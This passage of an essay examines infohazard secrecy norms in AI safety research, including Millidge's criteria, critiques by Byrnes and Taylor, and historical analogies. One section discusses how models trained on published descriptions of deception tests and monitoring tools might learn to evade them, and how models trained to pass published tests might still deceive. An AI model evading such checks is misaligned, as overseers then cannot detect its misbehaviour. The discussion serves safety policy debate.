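| Hobbhahn and Chan | The researcher, with advice | Likely use for alignment against likely use for capabilities | None, though a senior colleague may disagree |
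| porby | A small group controls who can read | How sensitive each submission is | None specified |
| Ruthenis | Whoever is worried | That person's view of AI risk | None, but information you found yourself is exempt |

### Hiding text from the models

A few people wanted to hide some safety writing from AI systems as well as from the people who build them. Companies train language models on much of the public internet, which includes descriptions of the tests and tools that researchers use to catch a misbehaving model. A future model might learn from these descriptions how to evade those tests and tools. A commenter on porby's proposal compared this to posting your battle plans where the enemy can read them. porby thought that keeping such material out of easily collected training data took little effort and was worthwhile, but wouldn't give up much convenience for it. In porby's view, stricter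 measures would be aimed at an AI that could already exploit the research and trick or hack its way to a copy, yet somehow wasn't massively lethal without it.

One method is the canary string, a unique code that an author puts on a page so that AI companies can find the page and leave it out of training. It works only if the companies look for it. It doesn't cover summaries and discussions of the page elsewhere, which is why the commenter preferred never to post the most sensitive material. A model that can search the web may still read the page after training.

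Hobbhahn and Chan raised a related problem that doesn't depend on what models read. If researchers publish every test for deception, a company can train its models until they pass, and the models may still deceive people in ways nobody has thought to test for. Hobbhahn and Chan advised keeping some tests in reserve, as teachers do with exam questions.

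## Whether the label is used too often

Conjecture's levels, Kwa's staged secrecy and the other written rules depend on people recognising a dangerous idea when they have one. In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that people are bad at this, and that secrecy stops them from getting better. He had joined the alignment community fairly convinced that potentially hazardous ideas should stay private, but after seeing the norm in practice he came to think that people should use the label only in exceptional cases.

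### Why nobody finds out they were wrong

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way to train neural networks and believes it would make them far more capable. If she keeps it to herself, no outsider can tell her that somebody tried it years ago or that it has an obvious flaw. She probably won't test it either, because careful experiments are slow and fiddly, and Millidge wrote that people in alignment often look down on such testing as capabilities work. So she has to judge the idea by how it sounds, which is a poor guide in machine learning, where some very successful ideas would have sounded stupid to almost everybody.

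She also has little reason to check whether the idea is new, since a proper literature search is gruelling and she doesn't intend to pursue the idea. Millidge accepted that skipping the search may even be rational. But he wrote that people had often told him about ideas they considered "super infohazardous", and that when he finally heard the ideas, they had been in the public literature for years. They weren't better known because the evidence for them was mixed. Even an idea that is missing from the literature may not be new. Researchers can rarely publish a paper saying that they tried something and it failed, so several PhD students may have already tried the idea and given up.

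The researcher therefore comes away believing that dangerous ideas are easy to think of, and the next one will look dangerous too. Since nobody hears the idea, nobody can show that she was wrong, and her reputation doesn't suffer. Millidge compared this to a market where it is impossible to bet against a stock, so the price stays too high. (He thought that status and power made things worse, but the argument works even if everyone is modest and sincere.)

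The mechanism is plausible regardless of who describes it, because people improve their judgement by finding out how their past judgements turned out, and secrecy removes that feedback. It is less clear how often this leads people astray. Millidge was reporting what he had seen, and he named no organisation, person or idea. His sample may also be skewed, because he could only assess ideas that people eventually shared with him. The ideas people thought most dangerous may have stayed secret, and those could be better or worse than the rest.

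On LessWrong, a reader sympathetic to the argument asked for examples that were by now harmless. The only example given in reply was second-hand. A commenter who wasn't an insider understood that people at an alignment company had come up with chain-of-thought prompting (getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers) and had decided it was hazardous. If the story is true, they were right that the idea worked. But the commenter thought it obvious to any schoolteacher, and papers describing it appeared fairly soon afterwards, so keeping it private can't have gained much time.

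Testing an idea privately has become easier since Millidge wrote, because AI agents can now do the engineering. But if a researcher uses a commercial model, her idea passes through an AI company's servers.

### Millidge's four conditions

Millidge proposed that people should call something infohazardous only when they have strong empirical evidence for all of the following:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.
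2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. The machine learning community doesn't already know about it.
4. There is no reason to expect it to affect safety and capabilities differently, because it has no safety implications and is purely about capabilities.

He conceded that someone who really has found a technique that makes training 100 times faster should generally not share it. He also said he was arguing against overuse and didn't mean his argument as an absolute rule.

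Soares wanted proof that an insight was harmless, while Millidge's conditions require proof that it is dangerous. For many ideas, nobody can prove either.

Steven Byrnes, who had pressed MadHatter on what to do about an easy way to cause a pandemic, gave the most detailed reply. He thought the conditions might have improved things where Millidge worked, but he objected to them as a general rule. He preferred to ask what exactly a person is deciding to say, to whom, and in what context. Byrnes expects that AGI will need some basic new ideas, and that somebody has already proposed most of them and been ignored. A random person who announces the right one will probably be ignored too, but the same claim could do harm if it came in a keynote speech, from someone who controls research funding, or with code that others can run immediately.

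This matters most for a paper that is public but neglected. Under Millidge's third condition, a paper is not a hazard if the field already knows about it, but it is unclear whether a paper that forty people have read counts as known. A student who recommends it to a reading group does almost nothing to speed up AI, while a head of research at a famous laboratory who praises it on stage may send a hundred engineers to read it. Conjecture's rule against revealing interest in a published speed-up makes sense for people whose interest would draw attention to it. Applied to everyone, the rule leads to a problem Millidge complained about, that fear of hazards had stopped people sharing ordinary public papers and left alignment researchers less informed about AI.

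### Ideas that can't be tested yet

Byrnes also rejected the requirement that an idea already work at scale. He asked readers to imagine a world with modern aircraft but no rockets. The first rockets would be much worse than the aircraft, and they wouldn't fly at all until somebody invented rocket fuel. Inventing the fuel would be important progress, even though it wouldn't make any aircraft faster. He thought theoretical neuroscience was in this position, because a full understanding of the brain would be a recipe for very powerful AI. In his opinion, obscure theorists whose models did nothing impressive were doing the most hazardous AI work in the world.

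He is right that the condition fails here, because it would forbid withholding even an important insight if it came before the technology needed to test it. But nobody can yet tell the important insights from the many theories that will lead nowhere, so Millidge's feedback problem is also worst for untestable ideas. And by Byrnes's own reasoning about who is speaking, the danger comes from someone who collects the pieces of a theory and explains them well, while an obscure theorist who publishes one piece is unlikely to cause harm.

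Before strong evidence exists, Byrnes recommended waiting, as a commenter on 307th's post had. If capabilities researchers will probably publish an idea anyway, he thought it may make sense to keep it private, even if it has some use for safety. He made the case at length in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. A commenter there had argued that nobody can solve an engineering problem without being free to talk about it. Byrnes asked the commenter to suppose that Byrnes knew a secret, X, which was a key ingredient for building AGI and would also let the commenter work out a useful alignment idea, Y. Byrnes said he would keep X secret, because sooner or later somebody would publish it, and the commenter could then work on Y, having done other useful alignment research in the meantime. If a company such as DeepMind discovered X and kept it secret, its own safety team could work on Y, and the company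 would have more time because its competitors didn't know X.

In the same post, Byrnes argues that conceptual research can take years, that extra staff can't speed it up much, and that new ideas may need more years to win people over. If Y is that kind of research, starting it only after X is public could mean finishing too late. He answers that people can prepare for each possible version of X before they know which is right. That works when there are three or four possibilities, but much less well when nobody has thought of X. Waiting is therefore a good rule for an idea with a modest use in safety, but it is risky if an important part of alignment depends on the idea.

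### Ideas that help both safety and capabilities

Millidge's fourth condition has two parts that don't match. An idea that helps safety and capabilities equally doesn't favour either, but it does have safety implications. His explanation suggests that any use for safety rules the label out, so RLHF would never have qualified, since its inventors meant it as an alignment technique. Neither would chain-of-thought prompting, if anyone had foreseen that safety researchers would read the models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

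Nearly everything alignment researchers think of has some bearing on safety, so this condition would almost abolish the label for the people Millidge was addressing. He might accept that, but the condition also ignores how much an idea helps safety compared with how much it advances capabilities. An idea that helps safety slightly and speeds up training tenfold shouldn't be made public just because of the slight help. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on unpublished work at AI companies, treats RLHF as a grey area and suggests that decisions about publishing may have to be made case by case.

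People also err by being too cautious. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines H3, the language model design that drew on interpretability research. It says the work was unlikely to shorten timelines much, and that this kind of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. It nevertheless calls side effects on capabilities a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. One example in which the harm was probably small is weak evidence for withholding most of a field's good work.

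### When most alarms are false

Whether people overuse the label depends on how often they are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. As an invented example, suppose researchers have 1,000 ideas, 10 of which are hazardous. They flag 9 of the hazardous ideas and 198 of the others, and withhold everything they flag.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
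| Flagged and withheld | 9 | 198 | 207 |
| Published | 1 | 792 | 793 |

Only 9 of the 207 withheld ideas, or about 4%, are hazardous, because harmless ideas are so much more common than hazardous ones. Someone who later heard all 207 would describe the community much as Millidge did, even though its members catch nine out of ten real hazards.

The researchers may still be right to withhold ideas. Their policy prevents 9 harmful releases and gives up 198 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if one harmful release does more than 22 times as much harm as one harmless release does good. People can easily disagree about whether it does. Suppose that 500 people work on alignment and that publishing a typical harmless idea saves one of them a working week. Twenty-two such ideas save 110 days of work. A release that brings AGI one day closer takes a day from each of the 500 people, so withholding is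 worthwhile if the average hazardous idea would bring AGI a quarter of a day closer. If a typical harmless idea saves twenty people a week each, the hazardous one has to bring AGI more than 4.4 days closer.

Leake and Millidge could therefore agree about how bad people are at spotting hazards and still disagree about what to do. Leake thinks a harmful release brings the end of the world closer and that most publications help alignment very little. Millidge thinks the field can solve alignment only if large numbers of people build on each other's work, and that most secret ideas would hardly help the companies. One LessWrong commenter proposed comparing how many months keeping an idea secret delays capabilities with how many months the secrecy procedures delay alignment. The example leaves out the second delay. Keeping those 207 secrets also requires restricted folders and careful conversations,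 and it prevents some colleagues from helping.

Millidge's own evidence partly weakens his case, because if most flagged ideas don't work or are already in the literature, the world loses little when researchers keep them private. It does lose the few good ideas among the 198, but the larger loss is in the researchers' judgement. That is still serious for a small field, because a researcher who wrongly thinks she has found several routes to AGI may plan her whole career around them.

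The false alarms are also the easiest part to fix. Suppose the researchers show each flagged idea to one person who knows the machine learning literature well, and that person clears 80% of the harmless ideas and 10% of the hazardous ones. About 40 harmless ideas and 8 hazardous ones then stay private, and the break-even figure falls from 22 to about 5. A thorough literature search would also identify some of the harmless ideas, without the researchers telling anyone.

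Millidge doubted that a group of trusted insiders could manage this, because requests would swamp them and most of the insights the field needs would come from other people. But experts don't have to produce those insights to point out that an idea has already been tried. People already consult widely about other risky decisions. Before a team at Open Philanthropy launched two funding programmes connected with measuring what language models can do, one of its members sent a survey to 47 fairly senior people working on AI risk, asking whether funding the work would do more harm than good.

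Researchers could also check their own judgment by writing down each idea they withhold, with the date and an estimate of how well it would work, and looking two years later to see whether somebody else has published it. A similar review after a year led Kwa to think his own team had been overcautious. The check is imperfect for the reason Millidge gave about failed projects. An idea that nobody has published may be undiscovered, or it may not work.

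### How much difference one idea can make

The 1% figure reflects a real disagreement about how often a single idea matters enough to hide. Millidge thought people in AI safety believed too much in lone geniuses. Even Einstein made his early discoveries as a patent clerk far from the centre of physics, and he couldn't have made them if a few elite professors had kept the theory of the time to themselves. Likewise, if only the experts of 2012 had been allowed to know about later advances in machine learning, most of the people who have since improved it would never have entered the field.

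One LessWrong commenter answered that this was a claim about people, while the norm concerns ideas. Some fields grow out of a few compact ideas, and once those exist, thousands of competent people can work out the consequences. Somebody can therefore worry about exfohazards without thinking she is a genius, as long as she thinks she might stumble on one of those ideas.

The commenters tested this on Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon showed that any channel, such as a telephone line, has a single capacity measured in bits, and that people can send any kind of message over it almost without error below that capacity. Engineers had mostly assumed that different kinds of signal needed different kinds of line. One commenter argued that nobody else had been close to discovering this. Despite decades of noisy telegraph lines, nobody had produced anything comparable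 to Shannon's theory, and the first efficient error-correcting code came within a few years from a colleague who shared his office.

Others doubted that information theory would otherwise have come much later. Ralph Hartley had published an early theory of transmitting information in 1928, and error-correcting codes only became practical with digital computers, which were new in the 1940s. One sceptic pointed out that an engineer could find a simple code by hand, without any theory, by checking 64 cases. The transistor, which also came from Bell Labs, is a much clearer example of an invention that someone else would soon have made, because several groups were already working on the problem.

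The most useful suggestion here is that the time gained by withholding an idea depends on whether other people can already see the problem it solves. Many people were looking for a better switch than the vacuum tube because everyone knew it would be valuable, but hardly anyone had noticed that there was a general question about information to answer. If this is right, withholding gains little when an idea solves a problem that every AI company is already working on, such as making training cheaper, but might gain years when it reveals a problem nobody has noticed. The ideas most often flagged in Millidge's account, clever tricks that turned out to be in the literature, plainly address problems people already knew about. Ideas that answer unnoticed questions are much rarer and the hardest to test.

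### What surveys there are

No published survey seems to have counted how often AI safety researchers withhold work or asked them why. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) comes closest. It reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, which has its own alignment research programme. Respondents generally disagreed that alignment research with some chance of advancing capabilities should be avoided. They also generally expected, wrongly, that their colleagues would see safety and capabilities work as incompatible.

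This misjudgement could lead researchers to overuse the label even if none of them is overcautious. A researcher who has no worries about her own result may keep it private because she thinks her colleagues would disapprove, and they may do the same because they expect her to disapprove. The survey didn't cover this, and its question was about doing research, not publishing it. AE Studio interpreted the responses to mean that alignment researchers think capabilities are advancing too fast for their own work to add much, but that is a guess about their reasons. Respondents were recruited mainly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and neither MIRI nor Conjecture appears among the employers they chose to name, so the people with the strictest rules may be missing.

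In an earlier survey of the wider field, a strong majority of AI and machine learning researchers thought that institutions should review work for potential harms before publication. Those researchers could still agree with Millidge, since reviewers can conclude that a paper is harmless.

Interviews give more detail about secrecy but no numbers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on conversations with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Ajeya Cotra thought that some researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive, and Adam Gleave thought that many groups should be less secretive. But Gleave also counted creating hype about AI, one of the things secrecy is meant to prevent, among the community's big mistakes. No MIRI staff were available for an interview, so nobody presented MIRI's side.

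McLean also reports an argument that secrecy is a sign of weak results, partly because a group with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. The argument is less convincing when a group sincerely fears its results, since it would try hardest to hide the impressive ones.

AI companies leave a good deal of safety work unpublished, often for reasons unrelated to hazard. *On closed-door AI safety research* collected accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company didn't publish most of its safety work, which he said focused on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it did publish most of its research relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to that risk. Google DeepMind had reportedly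 introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that it considered strategic. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

The post's author suspected that lack of time and other ordinary causes explained most of the unpublished work, but also listed competition, bad publicity and hazard as possible reasons. Counting unpublished work therefore wouldn't measure how often people use the infohazard label. A survey would have to ask researchers how many results they had withheld because of hazard, how many of those somebody else later published, and how many had turned out to work. Researchers could answer these questions without describing their ideas.

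## Whether secrecy protects insiders from criticism

An honest community could make all the mistakes Millidge described. He also thought that the infohazard label protects the people who use it from criticism, and that a cynical leader could exploit this. Such complaints usually combine four accusations: that the label ends conversations, gives status to people with secrets, entrenches whoever decides who may know the secrets, and is sometimes used in bad faith. These accusations need separate evidence because only the last requires a bad motive.

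### Arguments with secret premises

In 2019, two years after leaving MIRI, Jessica Taylor described an unnamed AI organisation. People there said that AGI was probably coming within 20 years, that many of their reasons for thinking so were secret, and that they had to stay secret because revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. When Taylor told a colleague about this, he called it a really good lie, one "that can't be disproven".

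The people there may have sincerely believed what they said. But an outsider who doubted the 20-year figure had no stated reasons to criticize, and could only ask how often a group with bad reasons would also say they had to stay secret. If deluded and well-informed groups are equally likely to say this, it is not evidence either way. If well-informed groups say it twice as often, someone who began at even odds should think it two-thirds likely that the reasons are good.

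Taylor expected deluded groups to do it often, because predicting AGI soon attracts money. One of her comparisons was the Human Brain Project, which won a promise of over a billion euros in European funding after its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, which he failed to do. Commenters answered that researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had an incentive to sound sceptical.

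Taylor's doubts about short timelines have held up poorly. AI systems now do a good deal of the research at the companies that build them, and one commenter admitted six years later to having been far too pessimistic about AI's economic effects. So MIRI, which kept its reasons secret, was probably closer to the truth than Taylor was. But anyone who believed MIRI in 2019 was taking its word, and many people reached similar dates from public trends, so MIRI's secret reasons may have added little.

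Secrecy can also let a critic win an argument. One commenter imagined Alice, who won't discuss biological weapons in public for fear of giving terrorists ideas. A critic who thinks she exaggerates the danger writes a post saying that such weapons are very hard to use and that defences against them waste money. Alice could refute the post by listing the steps for using one, but she thinks the list would do more harm than the post.

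Something similar may have happened in the 1960 American presidential election. John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union was ahead. Photographs from secret spy flights gave this claim little support, but the government didn't publish them, so it couldn't prove that it was right. Its vice-president, Richard Nixon, narrowly lost, and Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* mentions the election as a case where secrecy possibly affected the result. Taylor also used the missile gap, as an example of a lie by the Air Force, though a commenter objected that the source she linked described failed intelligence and political manipulation.

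A reader of her 2019 essay suggested a compromise in which someone with secret reasons publishes the forecast, says roughly how much of it rests on technical views they won't share, and explains the rest. For example, a forecaster might say that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2035, and that two-thirds of her confidence comes from public trends and the remainder from ideas she is keeping private. Critics could then challenge the part based on public trends.

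Sharing a conclusion while withholding the reasons isn't always safe, because the conclusion can reveal them. A commenter gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified with plainly unrealistic savings. Soviet officials assumed the Americans had a secret use for it and built a copy to be ready. If there had been a secret use, they might well have found it by asking what the Americans knew. An AI forecast is a much weaker clue than a spacecraft, particularly now that AI companies announce their own timelines.

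An organisation can show that it doesn't use the "infohazard" label to shut down discussion by sharing whatever reasons it safely can, and by sometimes changing its mind when outsiders criticise them. MIRI's record on this is mixed. Soares listed the drawbacks of the 2018 policy himself, but according to Taylor, MIRI had discouraged her forecasting post the year before.

### Harmful to whom?

People who get no explanation have to guess why. In 2021 Taylor argued that they should suspect a conflict of interest. Rationalists often distinguish mistake theory, on which people disagree because some of them have the facts wrong, from conflict theory, on which they disagree because they want different things. People who warn about infohazards usually talk as though everybody is on the same side. Taylor thought that the word mostly makes sense when they aren't. Her argument goes roughly like this:

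1. A perfectly rational person acting alone can never expect to be worse off for learning something.
2. So if a fact does harm by spreading, either people aren't perfectly rational or they want different things.
3. Most of the hazards in Bostrom's catalogue involve people who want different things.
4. People who withhold a fact for somebody else's good have usually chosen to learn it themselves, and rarely regret it.
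5. Talk of infohazards is therefore evidence of a conflict, and often of one that somebody is hiding.

The first step is a standard result in decision theory, that someone choosing between options can't expect to do worse by learning more first, because she is free to ignore what she learns. Suppose a donor can fund a safe project worth 6, or a risky one with an even chance of being worth 10 or nothing. Without more information, she picks the safe project, since the risky one is worth 5 on average. If she can find out beforehand how the risky one would go, she funds it in the good case and the safe one in the bad case, which gives her 8 on average. Real people do sometimes lose by learning things, such as the end of a film they haven't seen.

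The result can also fail when several people have to coordinate, even if they all want the same thing. In Taylor's example, two friends who can't contact each other both go to the only coffee shop they know. If a billboard tells them both about another shop, they may end up in different places. She had trouble finding even this example, and it works only if the two shops are about equally attractive.

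In the third step, Taylor went through the 33 types of hazard in Bostrom's paper and found an adversary or some clash of interests in about two-thirds of them. She admitted that this proves little, since his examples might not be typical. Her fourth step was about double standards. She noted that Bostrom lists disappointment among the hazards of information, yet has spent much of his career thinking about human extinction. Cult leaders tell followers that they aren't ready for some teaching, and the followers then lack the information to judge whether that is true.

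One of Taylor's cases shows how to look for the conflict. A large technology company didn't allow its engineers to read the GDPR, Europe's privacy law. Lawyers read it and gave the engineers guidelines instead. Taylor thought this benefited the company rather than the engineers, since the company couldn't have followed the law to the letter and still offered its service. Engineers who had never read the law couldn't testify that the company was knowingly breaking it.

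A commenter objected that English already has a word, "secret", for information that helps the person who learns it and harms somebody else. Taylor replied that Soares had often used "infohazard" at MIRI to mean dangerous technological secrets. In a later discussion, another reader thought the term was a bad idea because it sounds like information everyone should want suppressed but can technically mean "information I want suppressed".

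Even if all five steps hold, the person keeping quiet may be in conflict with a third party rather than with the person asking.

| What someone withholds | Who would suffer if it spread | Who decides | Who is in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of a novel | The reader | The reader, if asked first | Nobody |
| Evidence that a director wasted donations | The director | The director | The director and the donors |
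| A recipe for a deadly virus | Nearly everyone | Whoever found it | A few attackers and everybody else |
| A much faster way to train AI | Everyone, if AGI goes badly | Whoever found it | Perhaps nobody |

A biologist who withholds the recipe has no conflict with most readers. She is worried about one in a million, and her conflict with that reader isn't hidden. The training method fits Taylor's argument even less well, because an engineer who uses it to build AGI doesn't want to die any more than the researcher who withheld it. They disagree about whether AGI is dangerous, so mistake theory applies. When a commenter suggested that differing beliefs can also make information harmful, Taylor agreed that they have largely the same effects as differing goals.

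Taylor's objection therefore applies much more to withholding information for the listener's own good, as in the ban on Roko's post, than to the AI safety norm. Her argument about who decides what to withhold is stronger. Whoever found the training method can sincerely believe it is dangerous and also benefit from secrecy, which spares them from learning that the method is old or doesn't work. Taylor cited the poker saying that if you can't tell who the sucker at the table is, it's you, and advised working out who loses from secrecy about an infohazard as well as who gains.

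### Secrets and status

In Millidge's account of status, someone who says she has a hazardous idea is claiming to be clever enough to have had it and responsible enough to keep it quiet. Nobody can ask to see the idea, so she gets the credit even if it is worthless or doesn't exist. Inside an organisation, senior people hear more secrets than junior ones, so access to secrets becomes a sign of rank and people compete for it. Working on a secret project shows that managers trust an employee, and colleagues who aren't on one may infer that they are trusted less.

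Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor who had run a defence laboratory, had already argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy in weapons research changes what people get rewarded for. Academic scientists get ahead by publishing, which lets a young outsider embarrass an eminent professor. When nobody can publish, researchers get ahead by pleasing their superiors, and "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". He acknowledged that scientists like him start with a strong bias towards openness.

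The evidence from AI safety is thin. Millidge reported what he had seen, without names or numbers. Taylor collected jokes on Twitter in which "infohazard" meant something exciting that other people don't want you to know, which at least shows that the word has some glamour. Conjecture, which had strict rules, gave its staff a list of reasons to share information, including to stop people slowing each other down in order to look better. Conjecture therefore saw the danger, though that doesn't mean it had happened there.

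Some evidence suggests that secrecy does not reliably bring prestige. Larks, who compared AI safety charities every year, found it harder to justify giving to MIRI once it stopped publishing, despite thinking its staff intelligent and sincere. Perhaps secrecy raises people's standing among colleagues but lowers it among strangers, which would fit both Larks's and Millidge's accounts.

An experiment could settle a good part of this. A grant-maker could show reviewers two versions of the same application, one with an added sentence saying that the applicant has further results too hazardous to describe. If reviewers rate both versions equally, or prefer the one without the sentence, Millidge is wrong at least about strangers. Testing colleagues would be harder. An organisation could survey staff anonymously about whom they would consult on a technical question, then check whether they choose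 the people with the most secrets or those with the best public work.

Researchers who publish openly also compete for prestige. Academics choose topics that will get citations, and a forum commenter suggested that employers sometimes hire the candidate from Harvard because nobody will blame them if it goes wrong. Soares wanted privacy partly to free his researchers from imagining how their work would look. One participant in the 2019 discussion observed that research institutes can also gain from publicity about danger, since a technology with great risks needs experts to explain it. Vanity can therefore affect both secret and open research, but rivals can read an open paper and say that it's wrong.

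One LessWrong post proposed that people who do secret research, whom it called "sorcerers", should have secure funding, but that nobody should take instructions from them on the basis of what they won't share. On this view, someone can reasonably bet that a group will do well in private and still ignore its advice. This may be hard in practice, because people tend to assume that anyone worth funding is worth listening to.

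### Who decides who may know

The people who judge whether something is hazardous are usually senior, and they know the most secrets. A junior person who thinks these people are too cautious can't easily argue, because the examples that would settle the matter are also secret. Conjecture's written policy made its chief executive the coordinator who knew every secret project, so the same person made the decisions and was best placed to check them.

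The clearest complaint that secrecy protects insiders from criticism comes from outside AI, in effective altruism's work on biosecurity, which aims to prevent catastrophic pandemics. A member of that community wrote that even senior professionals disagree about what counts as an infohazard, so newcomers can't learn the standard by watching them. Asking doesn't help much, because explaining why something is hazardous can spread the dangerous information. The same person wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff effectively controlled who could organise people in the field, were more cautious than other experts, and had too little time for the private conversations where others could learn or dispute their reasoning.

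The writer thought this led to deference. A biosecurity researcher who commented on the draft described a "gospel" of approved ideas, mainly protective equipment and ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, and wrote that people had asked them "one too many times" which of the two they would work on. Many other defences would be safe to discuss, but people were reluctant to explore them.

Deference can hide practical problems, such as the cost of protective equipment. In the essay's calculation, powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so the annual cost would be about $8 billion before storage. A government would want to know which pandemics would justify the expense and whether the respirators would work in them, but advocates who think the answer is hazardous can't give it. One professor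 who was sympathetic to the movement couldn't understand how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they couldn't discuss. Nonlinear's digest of writing on information hazards also notes that outsiders find it hard to join a field or debate the reasons for its censorship.

This testimony comes from a few people, some of them anonymous, and a grant-maker at another foundation offered a milder explanation. He agreed that the field was too opaque but thought infohazards were only one cause. His own programme shared little because writing things up takes time and because it worried about donor relationships and public relations, obstacles he thought were easier to remove. If he is right, people are blaming the infohazard label for ordinary reticence, much as they did at MIRI. One way to check is to look at what a funder publishes on harmless subjects, such as how it compares two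 ways of supporting a treaty. If it publishes little about those either, infohazards aren't the main reason.

Kantrowitz explained why entrenched decision-makers make worse decisions. Ordinary errors embarrass nobody important, so people correct them even in a secret project. But powerful people want to keep what he called cherished errors, for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Critics attack these errors in journals and at meetings when the science is open, but in a secret project they have nobody outside to appeal to, and the argument becomes a contest of influence conducted in technical language.

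MIRI does not fit this theory well. Soares and Yudkowsky had invented much of the closed research programme that began in 2017, so it was the kind of project a leader might cherish. Yet Soares announced in 2020 that it had largely failed, sooner than Kantrowitz would have expected.

Kantrowitz also thought that the damage grows over time. He called corruption a "progressive disease", which spreads as people see colleagues use secrecy to get ahead and suffer no consequences. In his view, a new organisation staffed by people with the habits of open science may do well in secret for a while. He explained the success of secret research in the Second World War this way, and was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

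Whether the harm from secrecy grows over time matters a lot. Suppose secrecy brings a group 10 units of benefit a year. If it also does a steady 2 units of harm a year, the group should carry on indefinitely. If the harm is 2 units in the first year, 4 in the second and so on, the group stops gaining in year five, and by the end of year nine the losses have cancelled all its earlier gains. To insiders, the first four years would look like proof that the policy works. A rule with no end date, like MIRI's in 2018, is therefore much riskier if Kantrowitz is right that the harm grows.

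A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum found the essay persuasive but short on evidence, and added that private companies routinely develop products in secret without obvious decay. Competition may explain this, since a company that declines loses customers, and most companies reveal the product within a few years. An alignment nonprofit has no customers to lose and might never reveal anything.

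In the discussion that followed, a critic with a background in biosecurity agreed that secrecy does harm but doubted that the harm keeps growing. He argued that the National Security Agency and the big defence contractors had worked in secret for decades, yet didn't seem dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. He admitted that this was a rough impression, since bigger budgets might have hidden a decline. But he thought that anyone claiming such a decline should have to show evidence of its effects.

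Cryptography provided much of the evidence on both sides. One commenter believed the NSA was about 30 years ahead of public research, and another offered to bet against this at 15 to 1. The best-documented lead is shorter, at about 16 years. In 1974 IBM engineers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, and at the NSA's request they kept it secret until academics published it around 1990. This suggests that some secrets keep their value much longer than Kantrowitz thought.

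Admiral Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, had objected to a handful of mathematicians doing cryptography in the open, because they might show foreign governments that their own codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that Inman must therefore think foreign agencies, with all their secret staff, would miss what a few academics could find. If so, the NSA might be missing things too. Kantrowitz proposed that governments fund small open programmes, run by people with no access to the secrets, alongside the secret ones. These people couldn't leak the secrets, and their work would give the public some independent evidence about whether the secret programme makes sense.

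The biosecurity writer suggested more modest measures: a written manual on what counts as hazardous, a trusted person whom newcomers could text with questions, and a restricted forum. Even an overly cautious manual would help, because junior people could then challenge its guidance.

### Hiding things on purpose

Millidge thought a cynical leader could use infohazards to keep staff from comparing notes about bad behaviour, to demand obedience by hinting at a secret justification, and to threaten anyone who spoke up. This could plausibly happen in AI, as governments have done similar things. Around 1970 John Foster, who ran the Pentagon's research, publicly cited a confidential report by advisers on the Safeguard missile defence system. The physicist Sidney Drell, one of the advisers, said that Foster had credited them with recommendations they never made. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel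 use the case in their book *Advice and Dissent* to show how officials misrepresented secret scientific advice.

The public couldn't have caught this because they couldn't read the report. Drell could read it, and he was willing to speak up. So in an AI organisation, it matters a great deal whether staff who know a secret may publicly contradict what their leader says about it. A rule that forbids them to discuss the secret at all protects a dishonest leader as much as an honest one.

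President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information banned officials from using secrecy to hide crimes, inefficiency, mistakes or embarrassment. Kantrowitz said this amounts to ordering criminals not to conceal their crimes, and that the ban is also a list of what people use secrecy for. Conjecture's policy also limits secrecy, covering only information that could speed up AGI. Such rules make an abuse easier to call out once somebody finds it, and MIRI's 2018 announcement did not offer even that.

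No one seems to have documented a case of an AI safety leader using the infohazard label to cover up something unrelated to hazard. Millidge accused nobody by name. Taylor suspected that MIRI's rule against asking colleagues about their projects served to isolate people, but it could also have been an honest mistake. Secrecy makes evidence of abuse hard to find, so the lack of such evidence is a weaker sign of innocence than usual, but that doesn't justify treating particular people as guilty.

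In 2019, critics objected to Taylor calling short AI timelines a scam. One was wary of using that word for people who honestly report biased reasoning, and said she would surely be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased like everybody else. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff's investors lost their money in his pyramid scheme no matter how clearly he admitted to himself what he was doing. Another commenter added that Charles Ponzi had started with a plausible business idea.

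Both sides have a point, since they are asking about different things. A donor deciding whether to trust a secret research programme needs to know if anyone can catch its errors, and the director's sincerity hardly affects the answer. Accusing the director of fraud is a claim about intent and requires evidence of it. The accusation can also hinder reform, because honest people who hear that secrecy is a scam will defend their honesty, which was never the problem, and leave the rules unchanged.

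Someone with a secret can do a good deal to earn trust without revealing the secret. A group that says it has found a faster way to train AI could train a model on its own machines while an outsider times the run and reports the result without seeing the method. For secrets that can't be demonstrated, one participant in the 2019 discussion doubted that everyone would trust any one person to judge them, but thought that two people could still find a third whom both trust. Sceptics learn little if the organisation picks its own examiner, so it would do better to offer several names and let its critics choose.
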